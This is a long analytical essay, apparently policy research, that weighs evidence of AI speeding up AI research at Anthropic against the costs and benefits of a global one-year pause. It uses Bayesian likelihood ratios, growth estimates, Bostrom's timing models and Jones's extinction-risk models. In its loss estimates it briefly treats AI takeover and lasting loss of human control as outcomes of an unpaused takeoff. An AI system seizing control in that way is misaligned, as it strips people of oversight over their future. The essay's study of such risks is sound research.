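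Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that unreleased models raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and rule out the possibility that progress took a single step up with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise continued at its old pace. Someone looking only at public models could still argue for that possibility, so outsiders have a signal with a lower d′ than the company does.

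METR also tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

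Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) adds that they include METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

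As a result, the public has METR's verdict instead of the data. How much the verdict should count depends on how likely METR would have been to reach it if Anthropic were not accelerating. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is some reason to trust the verdict, because the team was probably not finding what it hoped to find. But METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions. It also disclosed that one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

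An earlier document illustrates how much information a yes-or-no announcement can lose. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up of its research from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's own cut-off for dramatic acceleration is a factor of 2, provided that AI is plausibly the cause, but with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, the company's data could not establish whether it had reached that cut-off. An estimate of 1.97 should leave anyone with nearly the same credence as an estimate of 2, and a quite different credence from an estimate of 1.

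### Other measurements from inside Anthropic

The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI does with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%, which looks more dramatic than a doubling. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this share as one of a set of metrics. The company grades tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, which no measured work had reached.

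To build the measure, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents from July 2026, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff did each task and a separate Claude model assigned the grade, so the company is using its own AI to judge how much its AI contributes. The July sample may also overweight tasks that staff took on only because AI had made them easy.

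Even an accurate 26% would not measure the speed of progress, because the AI-led tasks could be the easy quarter of the work and the rest could limit that speed.

Counts of code have a similar problem. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) listed several reasons why code output might exaggerate their productivity. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing. It may also speed people up more than twentyfold on minor code that nobody would have written before and that is worth only 5% to 20% as much as their normal work.

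Staff estimates are no more reliable. According to Cotra, employees say informally that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. But METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

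### Would the same findings appear without a feedback loop?

METR's assessment makes it very likely that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but p is the credence that this speed-up causes further speed-ups. To find the likelihood ratio, a decision-maker has to estimate how often a laboratory whose pace doubled only once would produce the same results.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, are a weaker rival explanation for the speed-up than they first appear. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original capabilities index, found a clear acceleration on several measures that seemed to coincide with these models' arrival in 2024, and their arrival could explain a speed-up with no feedback loop. But METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, already includes much of the benefit from reasoning models, and Anthropic then roughly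 doubled that pace. Epoch AI also cautioned that tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have sped up as much. That caution still applies, since METR's figures also cover mainly tasks with clear answers.

Other signals can accelerate because of how people add them up. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. Over that period, OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate moved towards Anthropic's as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. This could look like a feedback loop even if neither company's growth rate was rising.

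Cotra gives the best argument that a sustained doubling would be hard to explain without a growing contribution from AI. Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as better algorithms, so for overall progress to double, algorithmic progress must speed up by more than that, perhaps two- to threefold. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, a two- to threefold speed-up without extra computing power takes four to nine times the labour, because the rate of discovery grows only with the square root of labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the contribution from AI must keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough figure for the labour speed-up needed by now is tenfold.

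If this is right, a one-time improvement in tools would produce a burst of progress that soon slowed. But the calculation rests on a simple model with uncertain inputs. METR's July note included a guess that overall progress would double once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive, barely a third of Cotra's figure. A year is also a short time to tell a burst from a lasting change.

This disagreement can change whether a pause is justified. Suppose, for illustration, that METR had a 75% chance of reporting a doubling if takeoff had begun and a 25% chance if it had not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a 2% prior rises to about 6% and a 5% prior to about 14%. The report then justifies a pause for the person with the 5% prior but not for the person with the 2% prior. Now suppose that Cotra's argument persuades the person with the 2% prior that a doubling without takeoff had only a 10% chance.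 The ratio becomes 7.5, and their credence rises to about 13%, which is above the threshold. For this person, a pause is justified if the chance of a doubling without takeoff is below about 14%. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely, because no one has observed enough laboratories adopting powerful AI tools to measure how often their pace doubles.

A surprising result does not necessarily have a high likelihood ratio. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of an acceleration at least that large by November below 4%. This does not make the finding at least 25 times more probable with takeoff than without it, because the model already includes AI speeding up its own development.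 The finding was therefore improbable even on assumptions favourable to takeoff. The surprise is good evidence that something was wrong with the model, or perhaps with the measurement, but it is evidence for takeoff only if the finding would have been even less probable without takeoff.

It is easy to count the same evidence several times. A reader might treat the METR assessment, the 26% figure and the revised forecasts from Lifland and colleagues as three separate warnings. If each had a likelihood ratio of 3, multiplying them would give 27 and raise a 2% prior to about 36%. But METR worked from Anthropic's internal data, and Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as the biggest influence on their revision. The ratios can be multiplied only if the findings are independent of one another, given whether takeoff has begun. If all three warnings repeated the same evidence, the ratio of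 3 would apply only once and raise the prior to about 6%.

### Naam's case against a runaway loop

The futurist and novelist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but calculates that this feedback loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that each further step takes exponentially more resources as ideas get harder to find, and that developers may need better AI merely to maintain the present pace. He also interprets data from OpenAI as evidence that the loop is weak.

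A feedback loop can be real and still fade. If every gain in AI capability leads to a further gain one-fifth as large, an initial gain of 10 produces another 2, then 0.4, then 0.08, and the total never exceeds 12.5. If each gain led to another of the same size, the process would never fade. Naam estimates that the present loop is about a tenth to a fifth as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself in this way.

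The estimates of r that Chan and colleagues cite support the opposite conclusion, but only if AI does all of the research and a shortage of computing power doesn't slow it down. The disagreement is mostly about how well these assumptions, and Naam's own, match real laboratories. Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that the field needs better data.

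His article appeared in September, more than five weeks before METR's assessment. Naam's claim that there were no signs of runaway acceleration now looks weaker, because METR, which had access to internal models, has since found progress running at about twice its earlier rate. His main argument still holds, because progress can be fast despite a weak feedback loop when people keep adding money, computing power and talent from outside. Naam expected AI to progress incredibly rapidly by the standards of other technologies. Someone who shares his view would think a doubling fairly probable without takeoff, so they could accept all of METR's findings and barely change their credence in takeoff.

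Measuring the acceleration again later could distinguish the two views better than making the first measurement more precise. The speed-up should level off once the outside push stops growing if the loop is weak, but keep increasing if takeoff has begun. In one of their forecasts, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May and 1.7-fold in November. That increase is consistent with takeoff, but a speed-up that is about to level off also rises at first. Later measurements may be harder to interpret because models increasingly score so close to the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks that further improvement barely registers. Kinniment and colleagues report the same difficulty in METR's tests of public models, so the signal's d′ could fall while the models continue to improve.

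## What a pause costs when the alarm is false and when it is true

The running example sets the cost of a pause at 2 only for illustration. To estimate the real cost, we need a specific pause. Suppose every company in the world had to stop improving frontier AI for one year, while people kept using existing models. The pause has to cover every company because, according to the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), if the leader paused alone, a rival would overtake it after about 12 months. If the alarm is false, the cost C is what the world gives up by delaying ordinary progress.

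A convenient unit for C is one year's world output, roughly $120 trillion.

### Output that a false alarm delays

Economists disagree about how much AI adds to growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of a gain of about 1.25% over ten years to 0.12% a year. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook Update* (January 2026) estimated that rapid adoption of AI could add up to 0.3 percentage points to world growth that year. The IMF's medium-term range was 0.1 to 0.8 points a year, according to StratNews Global's *IMF Sees Steady Global Growth In 2026 Due To AI Boom*. The OECD's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* gives a higher range of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year for labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to AI. With slow adoption, the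 gain is 0.2 to 0.4 points, according to Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026).

A one-year pause would not cost a full year of these gains. Much of the growth over the next few years will come from businesses learning to use existing models, which the pause leaves alone. But the shortfall also doesn't end when the pause does. If new models would have added 0.2% to output each year, then output falls 0.2% below its old path and stays there until AI progress catches up with where it would have been. The loss is therefore

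**yearly contribution × share that needs new models × years to catch up**

The middle estimate uses a contribution of 0.4 points, half of which needs new models, and five years to catch up. The loss is then 1% of a year's world output. The low estimate uses 0.1 points, a quarter of which needs new models, and two years to catch up, for a loss of 0.05%. The high estimate uses 0.8 points, all of which needs new models, and ten years to catch up, for a loss of 8%. The shares and catch-up times are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out any benefit customers would have got from better models beyond what they paid.

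Progress might catch up quickly after a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory whose computing power keeps growing during a pause, so after restarting it passes later milestones faster than it otherwise would have. In that case, the pause mostly postpones the gains, although people never recover the income they miss in the meantime.

### Medicine, investment and enforcement

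When a pause delays a medical treatment, some people die who would have been saved. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Suppose a year of ordinary AI progress would prevent one in a thousand of those deaths. A one-year delay would then lead to about 62,000 more deaths. If each life is valued at 100 times the world's yearly output per person, the loss is just under 0.1% of a year's world output. Both assumptions are illustrative. Preventing one death in ten thousand would give a loss of 0.01%, and preventing one in a hundred would give 0.8%. Bostrom doubts that even AI close to human level would cut deaths quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then take years to reach most patients.

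A pause would also strand some investment. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026) attributes about a third of American growth this year to AI, largely because of spending on data centres and power. The American economy is growing at 2.3%, so AI's share is nearly 0.8 percentage points. Yicai Global's *AI Could Add Up to 0.5 Percentage Point to China's GDP Growth* puts AI's contribution to Chinese growth in 2025 at 0.3 to 0.4 points. If companies stopped building, much of this demand would disappear before the money went to other uses, and idle equipment soon becomes obsolete.

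The IMF estimates that a moderate fall in AI share prices, combined with tighter financial conditions, would reduce world output by about 0.4% in 2026. This is a reasonable middle estimate for a pause. The loss could be smaller, because data centres could still run existing models, or larger, because a halt might cause a worse fall in share prices, so we use 0.1% and 0.8% as the low and high estimates. Some of this loss may happen even without a pause. The IMF's October forecasts already assume that the boom in AI demand will moderate, as Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*. The fall in share prices should not be counted as a further cost, because it mostly reflects the delayed output already in the estimate.

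Enforcing a pause would cost little money. Even $10 billion a year for inspectors and monitoring would be less than 0.01% of world output. Bostrom worries more that a system strong enough to enforce a halt might push society towards totalitarianism, and that an exemption for national security might move AI research into the military. Nobody has credibly estimated the cost of either effect.

The pause might also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. It can happen even without weakness of will, if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting. In the middle case, a ten-year halt would leave output 0.2% below its old path in the first year and 2% below in the tenth, for a total loss of 11% of a year's output. A 5% chance of such a halt adds about 0.5% of a year's output to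 the expected cost. In the high case, the total loss is 44%, and a 10% chance adds about 4%.

| Part of C, as a share of one year's world output | Low | Middle | High | Lost or postponed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output from new models | 0.05% | 1% | 8% | Progress postponed, income lost meanwhile |
| Medical advances | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.8% | Treatments postponed, lives lost |
| Stranded investment | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | Partly lost, partly moved elsewhere |
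| Enforcement | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | Lost |
| Chance that the halt lasts ten years | 0.01% | 0.5% | 4% | Mostly lost |
| **Total** | **0.2%** | **2%** | **14%** | |

The middle estimate is about a week of world output, the low one is less than a day, and the high one is about seven weeks. If one unit in the running example is 1% of a year's world output, the middle estimate equals the example's C of 2. This match is a coincidence and doesn't imply that L is 20. If L were 20 in these units, the range for C would put the threshold anywhere from 1% to 70%.

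Economists could narrow this range most by studying how businesses adopt AI. Between the low and high cases, the growth estimates differ by a factor of 8, but the guesses about the share that needs new models and the time to catch up differ by a combined factor of 20.

### Why a justified pause may cost more

If takeoff has begun, the same pause may delay much larger benefits. Yeni Şafak's *AI could boost GDP by up to 45%* describes a White House report whose highest estimate, a 45% gain, assumes that AI could do every human task. If that gain were permanent, delaying it by one year would cost 45% of a year's output, more than twenty times the middle estimate of C.

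Explosive growth would raise the cost further. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* includes a scenario in which growth rises from about 2% to 18% a year, and cites former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that it could reach 30% or more by the end of the decade. At 18%, a one-year delay would leave output about 14% lower than it would have been without the delay, for as long as the boom lasted. Over ten years, the shortfall would add up to almost four years of today's output. The loss in well-being would be smaller than this suggests, because extra income matters less to people once they are much richer.

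These benefits materialize only if the takeoff goes well, so C₁ should weight them by the probability that it does, 1 − q. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, expects growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. On that view, a pause delays few benefits, so C₁ is hardly larger than C.

The threshold rises slowly at first as C₁ increases, then very quickly. With C = 2, L = 20 and full protection, it is 10% when C₁ is 2, 20% when C₁ is 12, 50% when C₁ is 18 and 100% when C₁ is 20.

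A catastrophe would permanently destroy the benefits of a good takeoff, so anyone who includes them in C₁ must include them in L too. Comparing a C₁ of 45 with an L of 20 therefore doesn't show that pausing is never worthwhile, because that L leaves those benefits out. Bostrom avoids this mistake by measuring both sides in years of life.

### Bostrom's surgery analogy

Bostrom asks when superintelligence should arrive on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people alive today. He argues that humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease considering bypass surgery than a healthy person playing Russian roulette, the comparison other writers have made. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will. The disease stands for ageing and the other ordinary causes of death, which superintelligence might cure. The patient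 might do well to wait for a better surgeon, though every day of waiting carries a risk too.

Bostrom's first model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. With it, Bostrom assumes that everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, life expectancy is about 1,400 years. If q is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching increases life expectancy when

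**(1 − q) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any q below 97%. The general version also allows for quality of life:

**q < 1 − (w₀m₁) / (w₁m₀)**

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and w₀ and w₁ are how good a year of life is before and after. The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence extended remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would fall from 97% to 33%, or to 67% if life also became twice as good.

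The 97% figure has no direct bearing on a one-year pause, because it compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's second model is more relevant. Safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people keep dying at the old rate. If the launch happens after t years, expected remaining life is

**E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − q(t)) / m₁**

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Bostrom calculates the delay that maximizes the total. The table gives some of the results, with those for a 3% yearly discount rate in brackets.

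| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None (none) | None (none) | None (29 years) | 14 years (76 years) |
| 10% | None (none) | 8 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11 years) | 14 years (16 years) |
| 50% | 6.8 months (7.5 months) | 2.6 years (2.6 years) | 3.9 years (3.9 years) | 4.6 years (4.6 years) |
| 90% | 8 months (8 months) | 1.3 years (1.3 years) | 1.7 years (1.7 years) | 1.9 years (1.9 years) |

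If safety research quickly removes most of the risk, a short delay is enough. If research is very slow, waiting achieves little. The longest delays are worthwhile when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily.

Discounting gives less weight to years of life the further away they are. It usually favours a longer delay because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add, but barely reduces the weight given to the risk of dying soon. The effect can reverse if life after the launch would be much better, because an impatient person then wants that better life sooner. With 3% discounting and a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 2.6 years, but if life after the launch would be twice as good, it is best not to wait.

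In a more detailed model, safety research accelerates once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause lasts 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5%, and 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%. Bostrom therefore recommends developing the capability quickly and pausing just before full deployment.

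### How much safety a year must buy

The timing formula also shows how much a one-year pause must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Waiting a little longer is worth it as long as E(t) is still rising. Setting its rate of change to zero gives the break-even point:

**required yearly fall in q = (1 − q)/40 − 1/1,400**

In Bostrom's model, one person in 40 dies during a year's delay, and each would have had a 1 − q chance of surviving the launch. The last term, about 0.07 percentage points, accounts for the year that people live while they wait. Without this term, a year's delay must reduce the risk by one fortieth of the chance of survival to be worthwhile, which is never more than 2.5 percentage points.

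Bostrom's own figure for deaths implies a lower threshold for pausing. The 62 million people who die each year are about 0.8% of the world's population, while the model's death rate of one in 40 would mean more than 200 million deaths. For a one-year pause, the actual death rate is a better estimate than the model's, which is too high because it spreads deaths evenly over people's remaining lives. Most people now alive are young enough to survive a short delay.

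| Risk of catastrophe (q) | Required fall at the model's death rate | Required fall at the actual death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 20% | 2 points | 0.6 points |
| 50% | 1.3 points | 0.4 points |

The assumption of 1,400 years barely affects these figures, because someone who dies during the delay loses the same long future as someone who dies in a catastrophe. Much smaller gains in life expectancy would make a delay easier to justify. If people could expect only 60 more years, a year's delay at a 20% risk would need to reduce the risk by only a third of a percentage point, even at the model's death rate. Discounting at 3% lowers the required reduction from about 1.9 points to 1.3, once the small credit for the year of waiting is included.

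The same reasoning gives a cost–loss ratio of (1 − q)/(40q), because, per person, a year's delay costs (1 − q) × 1,400/40 years and an unstopped takeoff has an expected loss of q × 1,400 years. If q is 20%, as in the earlier illustration, the ratio is 10%, the same as in the running example. It falls to about 3% at the actual death rate. If q is below about 2.4%, the ratio is above 1 at the model's death rate, so a year's pause would not be worthwhile even if takeoff were certain and the pause removed all the risk.

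This ratio is also the threshold for pausing if a false alarm costs as much as a justified pause. People who expect superintelligence to arrive eventually and probably go well have reason to accept that assumption, because halting ordinary progress for a year may also delay superintelligence by up to a year. The estimate of 2% of a year's output leaves out this delay, so for them C could be nearly as large as C₁. C would be smaller if AI progress caught up quickly after the pause.

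A pause in response to a false alarm may also do less for safety, because researchers don't yet have the dangerous system to study. If ordinary safety research reduces a 20% risk by a tenth over a year, the risk falls by 2 percentage points, which is barely enough to justify a year's delay at the model's death rate. In Bostrom's scenario, where researchers have the finished system, 3.6 months of research would reduce the same risk by about 6 points, and a reduction of only 0.6 points would justify a delay that short.

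### Objections and Bostrom's replies

The most common objection to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it leaves out future people, whose interests could justify a much longer delay. In the online discussion of the paper, Oliver Habryka argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Jan Kulveit objected that even people alive today want more than long and pleasant lives. For example, they want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end.

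Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view is one part of a reasonable morality, and not necessarily the view to adopt overall. It may still describe governments better than a view that gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live, since governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Bostrom thinks the effects of concern for family roughly cancel out, because some people would wait for their grandchildren's sake and others would hurry for their parents'. He accepted that the wish for humanity to continue needs a separate analysis, which the paper does not attempt.

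One reader tested how much this omission matters by rerunning the second model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the delay rose from 8 months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live about 1,000 years. So even modest concern for future people would change the paper's advice.

The same reader attacked the 97% figure on moral grounds. In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk can also mean the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Under the first model, it would therefore be acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this abhorrent. The reader argued that the original gamble is even worse for anyone who cares about the future, because it would probably leave no survivors.

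Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, so it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable". The model leaves out how unequally the benefits would be distributed and the possibility that extra years matter less to someone who already has many. Bostrom added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. This is a fair defence of the 97% figure, but the reader pointed out that later models also allow launching at high risk. Under the second model, if the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch comes while the risk is still 32%.

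Other readers questioned whether everyone would live longer. If the treatments reached only a few thousand billionaires, average life expectancy would barely change, and on Bostrom's formula there would be no benefit to weigh against the risk. Medical progress without superintelligence would also weaken the case for hurrying, because fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom agrees and finds that a large enough drop in ordinary death rates could make a much longer wait worthwhile.

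## How much is lost if a real takeoff is not stopped

The middle estimate for the cost of a false alarm is 2% of one year's world output. To compare the loss L with that cost, we need to express it in the same unit. Since L = qV, we need to estimate the value V that a catastrophe would destroy and the probability q that an unpaused takeoff ends in one.

### Putting a value on everyone's life

Governments already weigh money against lives when they decide, for example, whether to rebuild a dangerous road junction. They start from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this total the value of a statistical life, though it doesn't measure what any particular person is worth.

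Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) uses a round figure of $10 million for the value of an average American's life. Statistics Times' *GDP per capita of United States* puts American output per person at $86,145 in 2024, so a life is worth about 116 years of output per person. The World Bank series in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for United States* gives $84,534 for the same year, which makes it 118. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) uses a higher value of $13.7 million for 2024, or about 162 years of output based on the World Bank figure.

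By the lowest of these figures, a catastrophe that killed everyone in the United States would cost 116 years of American output. If people in poorer countries value their lives in proportion to their incomes, V for the whole world is 116 years of world output. That is 11,600 in the unit used for the cost of a pause, 1% of a year's world output. Valuing every life at $10 million, wherever the person lives, would make V about 670 years of world output. Many people would find that fairer, but the lower figure is a more cautious test of whether a pause is worthwhile.

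The prices people put on small risks may not apply to large ones, because nobody can spend 116 years of income to stay alive. The calculation is most reliable when the overall risk, pq, is well below 1%. If it is 0.3%, for example, V implies that people would give up about 35% of a year's output to remove it. Jones points out that Covid-19 had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and that Americans responded by cutting economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP. That is far less than 35%, but the cut did not remove the whole risk, and nobody chose it as the ideal amount.

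### Losses short of extinction

A takeoff could go badly wrong without killing everyone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists AI takeover among the challenges a takeoff could bring, along with highly destructive technologies, concentration of power and value lock-in. People might survive a takeover but never regain control of their future. The loss would then depend on what life was like afterwards. If each year of life were worth half as much as it is now, the loss would be 58 years of output.

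Recoverable damage costs much less. Covid killed more than 7 million people worldwide, about 0.09% of the population. If each death is valued at 116 years of output per person, the deaths cost about 10% of a year's world output. Adding a 4% fall in output brings the total to 14% of a year's output, or 14 units. If takeoff were certain to cause one disaster of that size and nothing worse, the threshold probability for a pause costing 2 units would be 2/14, or 14%.

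Forecasters expect smaller disasters than that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports estimates of the chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62% among AI experts and 70% among superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). But $100 billion is less than 0.1% of a year's world output, so preventing one event of that size would not come close to covering the cost of a one-year pause.

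The table below adds up the expected losses from these outcomes, using illustrative probabilities. The severe but recoverable disaster kills 1% of people and leaves output 10% lower for five years.

| Outcome of an unpaused takeoff | Value lost | Probability | Contribution to L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 11,600 | 2% | 232 |
| Lasting loss of human control | 5,800 | 4% | 232 |
| Severe but recoverable disaster | 166 | 10% | 17 |
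| **Total** | | | **481** |

Loss of control adds as much to the total here as extinction does, because it is twice as likely and half as bad. The recoverable disaster is the most likely of the three outcomes but barely changes the total.

### The chance that an unpaused takeoff ends in catastrophe

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, gives one high estimate of q, a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover over a full-speed takeoff. Takeoff here means the year and a half between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. With risk limits that still kept the United States ahead of China, the chance would be around 40%. Lifland and colleagues chose these numbers "for the sake of example" and describe themselves as highly uncertain about how hard it will be to align AI. *Risk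 Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the model of a laboratory discussed earlier, takes its 75% risk at full speed from the AI Futures Project, so that figure is not a second estimate.

Most other published figures are much lower, but they answer different questions.

| Source | Probability | Event | Conditional on takeoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 75% | Irreversible AI takeover | Yes, at full speed |
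| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | No, on rapid AI progress by 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 | The same | No, on slow AI progress |
| Survey of AI researchers cited by Jones, median | 5% or 10%, depending on the question | Existential catastrophe from AI | No |
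| Jones, baseline assumption | 1% over about a decade | Human extinction from AI | No |

An unconditional probability is lower than q whenever the forecaster thinks takeoff may never happen. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the chance of takeoff at 50%, and thinks all the danger comes from takeoff. Then q is 0.05/0.5, or 10%. If the researcher put the chance of takeoff at only 10%, q would be 50%. So a low overall estimate can come from someone who thinks takeoff is unlikely but extremely dangerous.

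The institute's "rapid progress" scenario is closer to what we need, since it describes AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. But AI could reach that level through heavy investment, without a feedback loop. The institute also didn't ask forecasters to assume that nobody would intervene, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. This makes the figures too low for an unpaused takeoff. However, the figures also cover several decades, which raises them by including dangers that have little to do with the takeoff itself.

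The institute also counts deaths, so a takeover that left people alive would not qualify, while a disaster that killed 11% of humanity would. V has to be the loss from the same event whose probability is used. The loss of life in a catastrophe that killed exactly a tenth of humanity would be 1,160 units, so a 5% chance of it gives an L of 58. A 5% chance of extinction gives an L of 580.

If we use extinction for V, L is 116 when q is 1%, 580 when q is 5% and 8,700 when q is 75%. With the middle estimate of C, the basic thresholds are 1.7%, 0.3% and 0.02% respectively. The running example's L of 20 corresponds to a q of only 0.17%. These thresholds are far below the 3% to 10% that Bostrom's life-years approach gave for a q of 20%, mainly because that approach counts a year's delay in reaching superintelligence, and the much longer lives it might bring, as a cost of pausing. The comparison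 therefore depends on the value placed on the benefits of a successful takeoff.

### How much extinction risk faster growth is worth

Two years before the paper on spending, Jones (2023) asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* how long society should keep using a hypothetical AI that raises consumption growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing human extinction in each year of use.

Another year of use raises consumption by a fraction g. It also brings a probability δ of losing everything. If v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, it is worth continuing as long as

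**δv < g**

For an American with 40 years left, $10 million is $250,000 per year of life. That is about six times the $40,000 of yearly consumption that Jones assumes, so v is about 6. Because this is below g/δ, which is 10, society should start using the AI. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar adds less to their lives. Society should stop using the AI when v reaches 10.

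How soon that happens depends on how quickly the worth of extra consumption falls, which Jones represents with γ. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the worth of another dollar, and v rises only with the logarithm of consumption. When γ is 2, doubling consumption cuts that worth to a quarter, and v rises much faster.

| γ | Consumption when society stops | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
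|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below today's v of 6, so society should never start. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, and they are mainly useful for showing how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions. When γ is 1, doubling the yearly risk lowers the acceptable total chance of extinction from one in three to zero. Keeping the yearly risk at 1% but raising γ to 2 lowers that acceptable chance to 4%.

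In a second model, all the risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting in return for 10% growth, or for a "singularity" that immediately makes consumption infinite.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
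| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, infinite wealth justifies barely more risk than 10% growth does, because well-being has an upper limit. On Jones's scale, a year of life is worth 6 at today's consumption and 7 at infinite consumption. The value of longer life has no such limit, so halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year raises the acceptable risk to between a quarter and a third.

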